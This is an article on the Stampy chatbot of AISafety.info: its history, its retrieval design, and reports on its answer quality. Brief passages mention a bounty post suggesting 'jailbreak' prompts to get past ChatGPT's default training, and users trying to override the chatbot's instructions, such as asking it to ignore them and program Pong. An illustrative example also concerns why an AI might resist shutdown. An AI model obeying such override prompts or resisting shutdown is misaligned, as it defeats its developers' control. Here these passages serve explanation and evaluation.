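# The Stampy chatbot: answering questions about AI alignment from a collected research library

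## What the Stampy chatbot is and how it came to be built

The Stampy chatbot is a program that answers questions about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). When a visitor types a question, it searches a collection of papers and posts on the subject, writes a short answer from the passages it finds, and links to their sources. It is on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that the video maker Rob Miles started. StampyAI, a largely volunteer group, maintains both. In a March 2026 copy kept in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, the site's home page invited visitors to "Ask Stampy" and suggested a few questions, such as whether AIs are conscious and what an intelligence explosion is. The page also carried a warning that Stampy can be inaccurate and that readers should always verify its sources.

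The chatbot uses a language model to write its answers. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product of this kind. Language models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false or unsupported by their sources. People in the field call these statements hallucinations. They matter more on a site for beginners, who are least likely to notice them.

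To reduce the problem of made-up answers, StampyAI's developers used a common technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The program first searches a chosen collection of documents for relevant passages, then has the language model write an answer from them. In *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, a short explanation for visitors, AISafety.info's editors acknowledge that the program will still sometimes make things up. They advise anyone in doubt to check the sources it cites, and the links make errors easier to catch.

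### Rob Miles, the first Stampy and AISafety.info

The name Stampy was used before the chatbot existed, for a Discord bot run by Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience on YouTube. Many of his explanations concern alignment, the question of whether an AI system that chooses actions to reach goals has the goals people wanted it to have. In *AI Safety and Solutions*, a May 2021 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Miles said that people enjoyed his videos but then went on with their lives because there was no obvious next step. YouTube's comment section was a poor place for conversation, and he didn't have time to answer every question well. He therefore opened a server on Discord, a group-chat service, at first only for the hundred or so people who supported him financially. He ran the Stampy bot there, naming it after a stamp-collecting bot in one of his old videos.

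This first Stampy searched the YouTube comments for questions and posted one to the server every few hours. Members discussed the question, and one of them, rather than the bot, drafted a reply. Others could stamp the draft, and once it had enough stamps, the bot posted it under the video. A member's stamp counted for more if that member's own replies had earned many stamps, so each member's score depended on other members' scores. Miles used a program to solve for all the scores together as a system of linear equations. He fixed his own score at one because he wanted the scores to be based on his idea of a good reply. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, compared the scheme to PageRank, Google's original method of ranking websites by the links they receive from other well-ranked sites.

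AISafety.info grew out of the same circle and also relied on human authors. Miles's volunteers wanted to build a single reference for both sceptical newcomers and people looking for a way to contribute. They also ran threads on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, where anyone could ask a basic question without embarrassment. Questions and answers from the threads could then be added to the reference. The site also used the Stampy name at first. Some people told the team that a cartoonish mascot would put off serious readers, so the volunteers made a more sober version called Alignment.Wiki and later settled on the name AISafety.info.

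By 2023 the site had about three hundred answers, with hundreds more in progress. According to AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, an appeal for funds from that year, these answers included introductions to basic arguments, summaries of technical work and responses to objections. Volunteers and paid editors wrote and revised them, which is slow work, and people can ask far more questions than a small group of editors can answer. The team therefore decided to use human-written answers for the most common questions and a chatbot for the "long tail" of uncommon ones.

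### The bounty

The team had this division in mind before it had a chatbot, and a software release and a cash prize led it to build one sooner. The developer of StampyAI's first prototype, ccstan99, recalled in *Chatbot with Your Data* (2023) that on 1 March 2023 OpenAI let programmers use the model behind ChatGPT in their own applications. Eight days later, a member of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, offered $5,000 for the best "conversational agent" built by the end of the month.

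The member was ArthurB, who wrote *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* (2023). The title refers to a joke bingo card filled with familiar bad arguments. ArthurB saw a wave of people, some of them influential, who were just becoming aware of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They seemed to be going through the arguments on the card one by one, and ArthurB thought a program could take them through these faster.

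ArthurB anticipated the objection that mass education won't help because coordination is too hard and only a technical solution to alignment will work. ArthurB partly conceded this, but argued that education could make the leading developers slightly more safety-minded, influence company culture, shift the range of opinions people can respectably hold in public, and gain a little time. ArthurB also argued that most LessWrong readers had not come up with these ideas alone, so any who dismissed outreach were dismissing the process that had brought them there.

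ArthurB also argued that newcomers would not read LessWrong's long founding essays, though they might read a list of common objections and replies. New tools let a builder go further in a weekend by indexing LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, and good papers and books, connecting the index to ChatGPT, and instructing the model to search for relevant material and answer "with infinite patience". ArthurB said the result would not save humanity or change the course of safety research, and the post offered no evidence that talking to a program changes people's minds. The argument seems good enough to justify spending a weekend and $5,000, but it would be weak support for anything much larger.

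ArthurB wanted the answers to reflect the documents' opinions as well as their content. He or she expected that builders might need "jailbreak" prompts, which get around a model's training, because ChatGPT played down the danger by default. StampyAI later described its own aim more mildly, as helping people understand the issues.

Several commenters pointed out that StampyAI was already working on something similar. One believed that AISafety.info had a chatbot running on "a very weak model". A reply on the project's behalf explained that StampyAI was then using language models only for semantic search, which matches a visitor's question with existing text of similar meaning. In the medium term, the team planned to generate answers by searching the alignment literature for each question and giving the results to a language model, probably one further trained on that literature and perhaps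 on the site's own answers. ArthurB thought the further training unnecessary if the search was good. The project ended up closer to his design than to its own plan on this point, since the team was still only considering such training at the end of 2023.

### The entries and the winner

The thread drew at least four submissions. StampyAI's was a prototype that ccstan99 had built in a couple of days, mostly from parts left over from earlier work on finding answers in documents. It summarised material from the site's own answers and from selected items in the Alignment Research Dataset, an existing collection of writing on alignment. The team called it a very early prototype and said its conversational side still needed considerable work.

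Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, three students at McGill University in Montreal, built AlignmentSearch in response to the bounty. They wanted it to discuss bad arguments about alignment and to guide newcomers past early confusions. It drew on the same dataset, and from the start it placed citations inside its answers so that readers could find the source of each sentence. Thomas Broadley took a simpler approach, following another commenter's suggestion to adapt a published LangChain example and using the articles on AISafety.info. LangChain is a software library that connects language models to collections of documents. A fourth entrant, Johnathan, submitted a bot on Discord.

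Others worked on programs but did not submit an entry. One commenter had a working program that searched the entire dataset, but only offline, and asked whether anybody still needed it. Another made a last-minute attempt, struggling with LangChain through Friday and most of the night, but had nothing to submit by morning.

ArthurB instead gave the $5,000 to a user named laserfiche, whose entry was "the best (and only, but that doesn't mean it's not good quality) submission". The word "only" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the thread, where StampyAI, the McGill students, Broadley and Johnathan had each called what they posted a "submission". The students had also sent theirs to ArthurB privately on Twitter. ArthurB may have considered the others unfinished or overlooked them, but gave no reason in the announcement, which promised that the winner's code and a demonstration would follow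 soon. A reply, apparently from laserfiche, thanked ArthurB and offered to help the other teams, since they were "all working towards the same thing".

The contest mattered to the Stampy chatbot because it brought together people who had built nearly the same tool in the same few weeks. The chatbot did not win the prize, so the prize is not evidence of its quality.

### From rival prototypes to one chatbot

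The entrants had little reason to keep competing. Broadley and the McGill students had both said in the thread that they would contact StampyAI about its conversational agent. One commenter had also mildly preferred that ArthurB either work with a project like Stampy or plan to integrate the result into an existing project later, because the commenter thought the field should have few educational providers and a uniform vocabulary.

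They compared their work on 13 April 2023. The slides for that meeting, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), list five demonstrations: the four submissions above and AlignmentGPT, by a developer named Craig. The name laserfiche is not on the list, so it is unclear whether the group saw the winning entry. The slides divide the job into three parts, which are the data, the service that finds passages and has the model write an answer, and the page where the user types. According to the slides, a good answer should avoid hallucinations, cite sources for further study and fact-checking, keep jargon to a minimum, match the reader's level and allow follow-up questions. The next steps included "integrating implementations".

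By July the merger was well under way. In *Chatbot with Your Data*, ccstan99 credited StampyAI's other developers with cleaning up the dataset and providing the infrastructure to put the chatbot online. Three notable features had come from the other projects:

- detailed citations, in an interface that displays the answer as the model writes it
- the use of LangChain to rephrase a follow-up question so that it makes sense on its own, which helps the program keep track of a conversation
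- suggestions for further questions

The post does not match these features to teams. The citations may well have come from AlignmentSearch, which had them from the beginning, but the origin of the other two features is uncertain.

The developers' accounts also differ on which prototype the chatbot developed from. The July post starts from StampyAI's own prototype and treats the rest as additions, whereas the launch announcement says the chatbot builds on AlignmentSearch. Both can be true, since the projects merged. AlignmentSearch did not continue as a rival. When its access to OpenAI's model stopped working, a reply on LessWrong directed its users to StampyAI's chat pages for the most recent version.

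### The announcement

The team spent much of the rest of 2023 on the human-written side of AISafety.info. When the team asked readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum that autumn to look for mistakes in the site's answers, the chatbot was still a prototype outside the main interface. *AI Safety Chatbot* (markov, 2023) formally announced it on LessWrong on 22 December 2023 for the AISafety.info team. The same text was also posted on the EA Forum. By then the public had been able to use some version of the chatbot for at least eight months, so the announcement was more a request for attention and feedback than a first release.

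The team hoped to serve both newcomers to AI safety and researchers and engineers who wanted to get up to speed on a particular topic, a wider audience than ArthurB had in mind. One advantage of using a language model, according to markov, was that it could adjust its answers to the reader's needs and technical level. As in March, the team called the chatbot "a very early prototype" and warned that it might give inaccurate or inappropriate information even though it cited references.

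At launch, the program generated the first answer to every question, then recommended human-written answers as follow-ups, shown on a darker background so that readers could tell the two apart. In an explanation for visitors that was probably written later, AISafety.info says that the program gives a human-written answer if one exists and generates its own only when it finds no match. Visitors then have no edited answer on the site to compare with the generated one.

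## How the chatbot finds sources and writes an answer

The collection that the Stampy chatbot searches predates the chatbot and began as part of a study of the alignment field. In 2022 a team at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme where small groups work on research projects, wanted to find out which subfields existed and how quickly they were growing, so it needed the field's writing in one place. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues argued in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) that researchers share ideas across many media because doing so is fast, but that this makes the field hard for young researchers to enter. The team released its data with the analysis and hoped someone would use it to build a search service for the literature.

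The Stampy chatbot is such a service with a language model added. Its developers' launch announcement and the instructions for their code describe how they meant the program to work, but not how well it works.

### The documents

The Safety Camp team started with an existing bibliography from early 2020 and added articles by hand, leaving out anything doubtful. When the team counted the results by year, alignment papers seemed to have become rarer on arXiv, the main site where computer scientists post papers before formal publication. The team suspected it had missed the recent ones.

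To find more alignment papers, the team trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, to give each paper a score between 0 and 1. The classifier learned to tell the alignment papers already in the collection from other papers they cited. The team trained it on 80% of these examples, tested it on the rest, and then used it to score the papers in arXiv's AI category.

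Papers that scored above 0.75 went into the dataset. The team chose this cutoff after skimming papers and looking at the scores of posts on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical work. Adding the new papers turned the apparent decline into a rapid increase. The classifier finds papers that resemble the ones people have already picked, so it may miss useful work that uses different terms.

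StampyAI later took over the dataset. In the launch announcement, markov said the team had updated it to focus more on "quality over quantity". The published version has 14,271 entries and takes up about 472 megabytes, according to its page, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. Entries average about 33 kilobytes, or roughly five thousand words.

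Earlier in 2023, the McGill students had used a 1.2-gigabyte version for AlignmentSearch. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but some of the difference is probably deliberate. The students included all of LessWrong, which has many posts on other subjects, while StampyAI lists only selected posts. The students sometimes found the extra material useful, for instance when they entered a description of a cognitive bias to find its name. But each irrelevant post also gives a chatbot about AI risk another chance to retrieve the wrong text.

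The sizes of the files that StampyAI uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023 give a rough idea of where the text comes from. The figures below are from its *alignment-research-dataset* and include some descriptive data, such as authors and dates.

| Part of the dataset | Size (megabytes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from arXiv | 117 | 27% |
| Alignment Forum | 80 | 18% |
| Individually chosen documents | 70 | 16% |
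| LessWrong | 56 | 13% |
| Blogs and organisations' websites | 56 | 13% |
| EA Forum | 29 | 7% |
| YouTube transcripts | 21 | 5% |
| Everything else, including AISafety.info's own answers | 11 | 2% |

The three forums together supply more than a third of the text, while AISafety.info's own answers supply only about 0.2%. On the Hugging Face page, StampyAI warns that LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. The warning is for people who train models on the data, but it also matters for search. If most of the passages on a question come from writers who expect disaster, even an accurate summary will be pessimistic. ArthurB, who wanted the answers to reflect the documents' opinions, might have considered this an advantage.

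### What "curated" means

Part of the dataset comes from seventeen blogs and organisations' websites. StampyAI chose these sites and a program copied everything on them, so although AISafety.info calls the dataset "curated", an editor did not necessarily approve each document. The sites include the research pages of OpenAI and DeepMind, the blog of the independent writer Gwern Branwen, and Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

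Forum posts get more filtering. Under the LessWrong post *LLMs for alignment research*, one commenter explained that the chatbot uses forum posts that "seem relevant and have a minimum karma". Karma is a score based on readers' votes. AlignmentSearch used a weaker rule, removing only LessWrong posts with negative karma, to make the program less likely to repeat foolish claims. Both rules remove posts that readers disliked, but they can let through popular posts that are wrong, because karma measures approval rather than accuracy.

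StampyAI also filters forum posts by subject. *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, StampyAI's instructions for the code that builds the dataset, describes a script that checks whether posts have the required tags. The script marks posts without them as invalid and flags them for removal from the search index. Developers can run it in a trial mode first to see which posts would be removed.

Individually chosen documents are the closest to what most people would call curation. Volunteers list them in a spreadsheet, and a script fills in missing details such as titles and authors. Anyone can suggest a new source through an online form or ask the team to remove one.

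### From document to searchable passage

Before a visitor asks anything, StampyAI's software has to make these documents searchable for the chatbot. For each source, a program lists the available items, skips those it has already processed and converts the rest to a common format. Each entry has fields for its title, authors, full text, web address, date, identifier and source name. The program rejects entries that lack required details and saves the rest in tables in a MySQL database.

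The next step is to split each text into chunks. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a few whole papers could leave no room for anything else. A short passage also tends to have a single subject, which makes it easier to match with a question. According to markov, Stampy's chunks have a fixed size, which is simple to program but can put cuts in awkward places. If a writer describes an argument in one paragraph and rejects it in the next, a chunk with only the first paragraph will look like an endorsement.

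The McGill students published more exact settings for AlignmentSearch, though Stampy's may differ. Each chunk had about 220 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes), or around 165 English words, plus some padding. The students also attached the author and title to every chunk, so a search for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, could find relevant passages by him even if they did not contain his name.

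An embedding model then converts each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Stampy stores these lists in Pinecone, an online database designed to find similar lists. AlignmentSearch used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, and the students paid about $50 to embed 1.2 gigabytes of text. OpenAI had recently cut its prices, and the students estimated that the new model cost about one five-hundredth as much as its predecessor. The same job would have cost about $25,000 at the old price, which helps explain why several small teams could afford to build these programs.

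Stampy also used an OpenAI embedding model at launch, but by October 2025 StampyAI's instructions specified one from Voyage AI, a company that specialises in embeddings. Numbers from different embedding models can't be meaningfully compared, so to switch models the developers have to embed the whole collection again and use the new model for visitors' questions.

### A worked example of the search

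When a visitor asks a question, the program embeds it in the same way and looks for the chunks with the most similar lists. StampyAI's instructions set up the Pinecone index to measure similarity by the dot product. To calculate it, the program multiplies the first number in one list by the first number in the other, does the same for the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. For lists of three numbers:

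a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃

The passages and embeddings below are invented, and each embedding has three numbers instead of the 1,536 that Stampy uses. In the example, a visitor asks, "Why might an AI try to stop people turning it off?" The embedding of this question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the collection contains three chunks.

| Chunk | Text | Embedding | Dot product with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
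| A | A system can't reach its goal after a shutdown, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| B | Some designs try to make a system indifferent to a shutdown. | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64 |
| C | Training a large model can take thousands of specialised chips. | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, so no chunk scores higher just because its numbers are large. If the program takes the two best matches, it will choose A and B. Chunk A comes first even though it doesn't contain the words "AI", "stop" or "turning". Finding such chunks is the main advantage of this method over a search for matching words.

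The program then puts the two chunks into a prompt, which might look like this:

> Answer the question using the sources below. After each claim, give the letter of the source that supports it. Write for a reader who is new to the subject.
>
> Source A: A system can't reach its goal after a shutdown, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running.
>
> Source B: Some designs are meant to make a system indifferent to a shutdown.
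>
> Question: Why might an AI try to stop people turning it off?

From this, a language model could write that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to keep running, citing A, and that some designs try to remove this reason, citing B. Each chunk is stored with the details of its source document, so the program can turn these letters into links.

A high score shows that a chunk is about the same thing as the question, but not that the chunk is correct. A passage arguing that no AI would ever resist a shutdown might score as high as chunk A. The program also uses the two best matches even if both are poor, unless its developers have set a minimum score. Without that minimum, it would have put two of these three chunks into the prompt even if the visitor had asked about football.

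### Writing the answer

Stampy's actual prompt has the same basic parts. markov described it as the text of the retrieved chunks plus instructions for formatting citations and structuring the answer. The model is supposed to base its answer on the chunks, but nothing in the design forces it to. It can also use what it learned in training, or misstate a chunk's content and cite it anyway.

Because instructions and other text share one prompt, a user can also try to override the developers' instructions with new ones. The McGill students acknowledged that people could easily get AlignmentSearch to produce nonsense this way. It rejected the crudest attempts, such as a request to ignore its instructions and program a game of Pong, but the students had not built a way to detect subtler ones.

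Follow-up questions are also difficult to handle because earlier messages take up room that the program needs for sources. AlignmentSearch kept the user's last four questions but only the most recent answer. The students considered having the model keep a running summary of the conversation, but expected this to be expensive and to lose most of the information. They thought it would be cheaper to embed the earlier exchanges and search them like any other text. LangChain already had tools for remembering conversations, and the slides for the developers' April 2023 meeting, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, mention three, which keep the whole conversation, keep only a recent part of it, or summarise it.

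Stampy rephrases follow-up questions before it searches again. If someone reads the answer about shutdowns and then asks, "Can we prevent that?", the embedding of those four words contains almost no information about AI, so Stampy might rephrase the question as "Can we prevent an AI from resisting shutdown?"

At launch, visitors could choose from three levels of complexity. The program used the same chunks for all three and changed only the instructions in the prompt. This is an easy way to serve different readers, but it simplifies only the answer, so a beginner who follows a link to check a claim may reach the same technical paper as an expert.

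To help beginners, the program adds one-sentence glossary definitions of common jargon as an answer appears. Readers see a definition when they move the mouse over a term. One such term is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. People wrote the definitions, so the language model can't get them wrong, but it may use a term in a way that doesn't fit its definition.

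The model that writes the answers has changed at least once. In the comments on the announcement, the team said it was using gpt-3.5-turbo "for now", the cheap, fast OpenAI model that powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time. By the summer of 2024 the chatbot was running on Anthropic's Claude, according to *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a team member's review of visitors' sessions from that June to early August. A change of model can change the quality of the answers even if the documents and the search stay the same, so any judgement of Stampy's answers applies to a particular period.

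### When the program uses a human-written answer

AISafety.info later adopted a policy of giving a human-written answer whenever one exists, which makes better use of the editors' work than the arrangement at launch. The policy depends on the program matching a visitor's question to one the editors have already answered, and in the summer of 2024 it did not always do so. Visitors who clicked on a suggested question got the human-written answer. On 25 June, however, someone typed in "What is instrumental convergence?", a question about the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. The program generated a new answer, although the site already had a human-written one.

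The reviewer suggested matching typed questions to existing answers by meaning. The program could do this mostly with existing code, by embedding the titles of the site's answers and comparing them with the question, as it does with chunks. The developers would still have to decide how close a match must be, because too loose a threshold would give visitors edited answers to questions they didn't ask, and too strict a threshold would leave the program generating answers that the editors have already written.

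## What developers and users reported about its answers

The three McGill students who built AlignmentSearch were the first to judge its answers. When they released it in 2023, they reported a "massive boost" in quality over ChatGPT used without a special prompt. They also thought its answers were as good as or better than those of two stronger systems, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing search. They said this was a qualitative impression, and they did not publish a list of questions, a scoring method or the answers they compared.

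The claim about ChatGPT is easy to believe, because ordinary ChatGPT answered from its training alone, while AlignmentSearch gave the same model relevant passages to work from. The claim about Bing is harder to accept without examples, because Bing also searched for sources, and the students described their program as a specialised Bing with a slightly weaker language model.

### A weak answer to a basic question

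One LessWrong reader tried AlignmentSearch for a few minutes and found that it had trouble with basic questions. As an example, the reader posted its four-sentence reply to a question about why people think AI is an existential risk. The first sentence was about a superintelligent system that improves itself, which could lead to catastrophes "like turning humans into paper clips". The second was a caveat that not everyone agrees and that some people find the problem too vague. The third was a claim that technical safety research is necessary, with a definition of such research in the middle. The last was a claim that human power could grow quickly without more existential risk if people develop AI skilfully.

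Only the first sentence addresses the question, and it leaves out the argument. The ability to improve itself doesn't give a system any reason to harm people. A newcomer needs to hear that the system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and that people might get in its way. The reply doesn't explain that the paper clips come from a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make them and which uses everything within reach. The other three sentences read like summaries of whatever chunks the search returned. Each may well match its source, so someone who checked only the citations might find nothing wrong with an answer that would puzzle a beginner.

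In the comments on *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, ArthurB had predicted that a program of this type was more likely to give an answer that was "irrelevant or off the mark" than one that contradicted the forum's prevailing views.

The students agreed that AlignmentSearch sometimes failed on basic questions, but thought this was very solvable. They saw fewer such errors when they ran the program on the full dataset, which they had not yet put online. They also hoped to favour better sources and to try HyDE, a technique in which the model first drafts a hypothetical answer and the program then searches for passages that resemble it. A draft answer to this question would probably mention goals and control, so searching with it might find better passages than searching with the question alone.

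A reader suggested writing a set of questions with good answers and making sure the program got the basic ones right. The students planned instead to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and asked people to report bad answers through a form.

### What a citation guarantees

Like AlignmentSearch, the Stampy chatbot relies on citations to limit errors. In the launch announcement, markov called the links "one attempt to stop the generation of misinformation" and said work to reduce hallucinations was still in progress.

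Each link comes from a stored record, so it should lead to a real document, but that document may not support the sentence that cites it, even if it is on the right subject. For example, a chunk might describe designs that try to make a system indifferent to being shut down, and the model might write that researchers have found a way to do this. A reader can find the error by opening the source, which is an advantage over an answer without links. But the source may be a long technical paper, and a beginner could easily miss the difference between trying and succeeding.

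Researchers have measured how often citations go wrong in other systems. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined three generative search engines, which search the web and write an answer from the results, and found that 40% to 68% of their citations were accurate. The engines often cited an irrelevant page even when a supporting one was available. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models on longer research reports. The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but were less reliable at citing pages that supported their claims. Searching more reduced their factual accuracy.

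Neither study tested Stampy, so its error rate could be quite different. Stampy may make fewer mistakes because its answers are shorter than research reports and its collection is much smaller than the web. But visitors are likely to notice a working link first, and the results in *Cited but Not Verified* are a reason not to treat one as proof of accuracy, even when it leads to a relevant page.

### Praise at the launch and the problem of feedback

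Commenters responded warmly to the December 2023 announcement. One on LessWrong wrote that many teams were building retrieval chatbots but that this was "the nicest I've seen". Under AISafety.info's post on the EA Forum, one reader called it amazing. Another suggested that it was "maybe a pivotal act" because a future version would convince everyone that AI safety matters. A pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's chances with advanced AI. None of these commenters quoted an answer or described a test of the chatbot.

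Some readers wanted to use the chatbot elsewhere. One asked for a version that other websites, such as AI-Plans, could embed, and for summaries of some Alignment Forum posts and answers to obscure questions about them. Another asked about a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with particular instructions and documents. Someone had already made one from AISafety.info's questions and answers. According to a reply in the thread, Stampy's own page showed the sources more accurately, but the reply gave no examples.

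The comments also showed that the team had limited knowledge of how well the program was doing. One commenter assumed that visitors could tell the bot what was wrong, since the team presumably had logs. Another doubted that anyone could find such remarks just by searching for the word "feedback". The first then suggested having a bot read the logs or asking visitors to use that word. The team replied that it logged everything but had no process for picking out messages meant as feedback. Its list of open requests already included thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a text field.

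The team's form for reporting faulty answers, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, requires an email address, the original question, the generated answer and the citations. Visitors have to copy in the answer and citations themselves. The reports can help developers find faults but not measure how common they are, because people don't fill in the form when an answer is good. The team has not published any results from the form.

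*AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* listed testing among the developers' next steps in April 2023. Eight months later, markov still described formal evaluation of the prompts as a plan. No one appears to have published an evaluation of Stampy's answers.

### One reviewer's view of the 2024 version

*Stampy chatbot usage recordings* is a team member's review of recorded sessions from the summer of 2024, when the chatbot ran on Claude. Many of the early sessions were developers' tests. The reviewer picked out a few sincere questions from people outside the alignment field and thought Stampy's responses all seemed satisfactory.

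One visitor asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its objective to something easier. The usual reply is that the AI would judge the change by its current objective, which it would be less likely to achieve if it stopped pursuing it. Another visitor asked about using "non-zero sum-ness", the extent to which everyone can gain at once, as a principle for alignment. They had to rephrase the question a few times before Stampy gave a relevant answer. A game programmer wanted advice on moving into AI safety.

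The reviewer did not report checking these answers against their sources or asking anyone else to rate them. "Satisfactory" therefore means that they looked reasonable to one informed person with a connection to the project. This is still better evidence than the praise at the launch, because the reviewer watched real visitors use the program and recorded its failures too:

- Some replies began "Based on the sources provided" when the program had not provided any. The reviewer traced most of the odd behaviour to a single bug, in which the summary of the conversation included the latest question, and had worked out a fix.
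- A question about whether AI will kill everyone produced an error message. Another visitor, who asked why people assume that future systems will be much smarter than humans, got no response within a few minutes.
- When a visitor asked what was behind the chatbot, it named Claude, then added a question of its own about the risks of chatbots, as if the visitor had asked it.
- In other sessions it said that Anthropic had built it. One visitor asked whether Anthropic worked with the Stampy team, and it said it didn't know.
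- Some references listed the authors' names twice.

Most of these faults are in the prompt or the software around the model, and developers can fix them without changing the documents. The chatbot resisted casual attempts to make it ignore its instructions, which the reviewer credited to Claude rather than to the team's work. People also used it in Spanish and Chinese and seemed satisfied. One edited, human-written answer, about warning shots before a catastrophe, was a single line that looked incomplete.

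A team with more resources can test a similar program much more thoroughly. The UK Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the testing of a chatbot that answers questions from official guidance. Its developers built their first prototype in July 2023, also with LangChain. They judge it on six criteria:

- whether answers stick to the retrieved text
- whether they address the question, and whether the program handles questions outside its scope correctly
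- factual accuracy
- completeness
- reliability
- the risk of inappropriate answers

Stampy's developers run automatic tests against questions with known answers, have experts read conversations, and monitor the live service. Nearly 70% of users in 2023 said the prototype was useful, but early testing showed its accuracy and safety needed work.

StampyAI's volunteers couldn't match all of this, but they could do a small version with little effort. AISafety.info has hundreds of edited answers. The team could hide some of them from the search, ask the chatbot the same questions and have editors compare its answers with the hidden ones.

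### A written FAQ or a general model

Two objections in the thread on *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* were about whether a chatbot like this was worth building. One commenter preferred an FAQ or a list of good responses, especially for sending to other people, and expected careful curation to be much more valuable than "even a somewhat good chatbot". Someone replied by directing the commenter to AISafety.info and asking for feedback or, better still, answers.

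That reply answers the objection only by pointing out that the project was also writing an FAQ. The commenter had a good point, because editors can correct a written answer once for all its readers, and anyone who shares a link to it knows what the other person will see. AISafety.info has since accepted this for common questions, and its policy is to give a human-written answer where one exists. That leaves the chatbot with questions nobody has answered yet. A fairly good reply to those may be better than nothing, as long as it isn't misleading, but editors are also least able to catch mistakes in these replies in advance.

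The other objection was that a strong general model would make custom tools unnecessary. GPT-4 had just come out, and OpenAI had announced a version that could take in about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. One commenter suggested pasting whole documents into its prompt and telling it to act as an alignment researcher who agreed with those documents, and expected this to work at least as well as anything people could build from weaker models and complicated chains of steps. Someone else agreed that plain GPT-4 would beat any custom solution, but noted that users would have to pay for it. A third commenter answered that a website could charge a small fee or limit the number of questions.

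The commenter who proposed the idea had also tried a ready-made retrieval product with GPT-4 and three documents, but it did not refute bad arguments very well. The commenter blamed the small number of sources and the method, because the product only searched and summarised, while newcomers needed an argument they could follow. AlignmentSearch's answer on existential risk had much the same weakness.

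In 2023 the long prompt could hold only about five of the dataset's more than fourteen thousand documents, which averaged five thousand words each. General assistants have since got around this limit by searching the web, where they can find many of the same papers and posts, and AISafety.info's own answers. Their citations have also become fairly accurate in some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

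Assistants that search the web still make unsupported claims. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages the assistants cited supported many of their claims, but some claims rested on pages they had retrieved and not cited, and others had no support in any retrieved page. The unsupported claims were less factual than the rest. A small tool with a chosen collection could in principle do better, but nobody has shown that Stampy does, so the objection looks considerably stronger now than in 2023. Stampy's clearest remaining advantage is probably its direct access to the edited answers, which belongs more to the FAQ than to the generated text.

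### A rival built to persuade

A later chatbot resembled the long-prompt idea. MikhailSamin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, presented a program meant to answer people's counterarguments and persuade them that AI could kill everyone. Its prompt includes about 290,000 tokens (more than 200,000 words) of material on AI safety. Its maker thought around a third of its responses were "basically perfect".

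When the post appeared on LessWrong in October 2025, one reader said the site felt like an attempt to convince, which put them on guard. The reader suggested asking people what they already believed before arguing with them. A member of the AISafety.info team replied that Stampy had a similar problem. The team had improved the chatbot a lot, the member wrote, but "we still haven't managed to foster its curiosity" in conversations with users. A more curious chatbot would ask what visitors think and why, and respond to their answers. The team member said that models pushed in this direction tend to agree with whatever the user says, while models left alone tend to stick to a view in their prompt. Stampy's prompt consists largely of passages from the alignment literature, so a model that stuck to it would repeat the literature's position to someone who had a different objection.

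The rival's maker thought Stampy was good at returning human-written answers, but that some of his own bot's answers were better than those, and that Stampy did not do well on very unusual questions. The Stampy team member believed it had improved a lot on unusual questions, particularly in a beta version, but admitted its output was too dense for the average person compared with the rival's. Neither gave examples, and both had a stake in the comparison. The admission about density is probably the most reliable part, since it came from Stampy's own side. The disagreement about unusual questions matters more, because the team built the chatbot to answer them.

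On the EA Forum, a user named titotal reported that every link in one of the rival chatbot's replies was dead, and that a paper it cited contained neither the 69% figure nor the passage the bot had attributed to it. MikhailSamin acknowledged that the bot made up links, which a note on the page warned about, but said that questions about surveys were rare and that the bot was good at the actual arguments. He also pointed out that, in the same conversation, the bot had told titotal that surveys did not show most machine-learning researchers expecting disaster. Stampy takes its links from stored records, which should prevent invented addresses but not misreadings of the linked documents.

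Unlike Stampy, the rival chatbot from the AI Safety and Governance Fund has published user ratings. The fund says the bot asks users how helpful a response was, on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). It reports a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46 from 24 ratings, and concludes that users moved nearly halfway towards having their minds completely changed. The ratings can't support this conclusion because the scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion. Someone can find an answer helpful without being persuaded, and one person who gave a zero had already been convinced.

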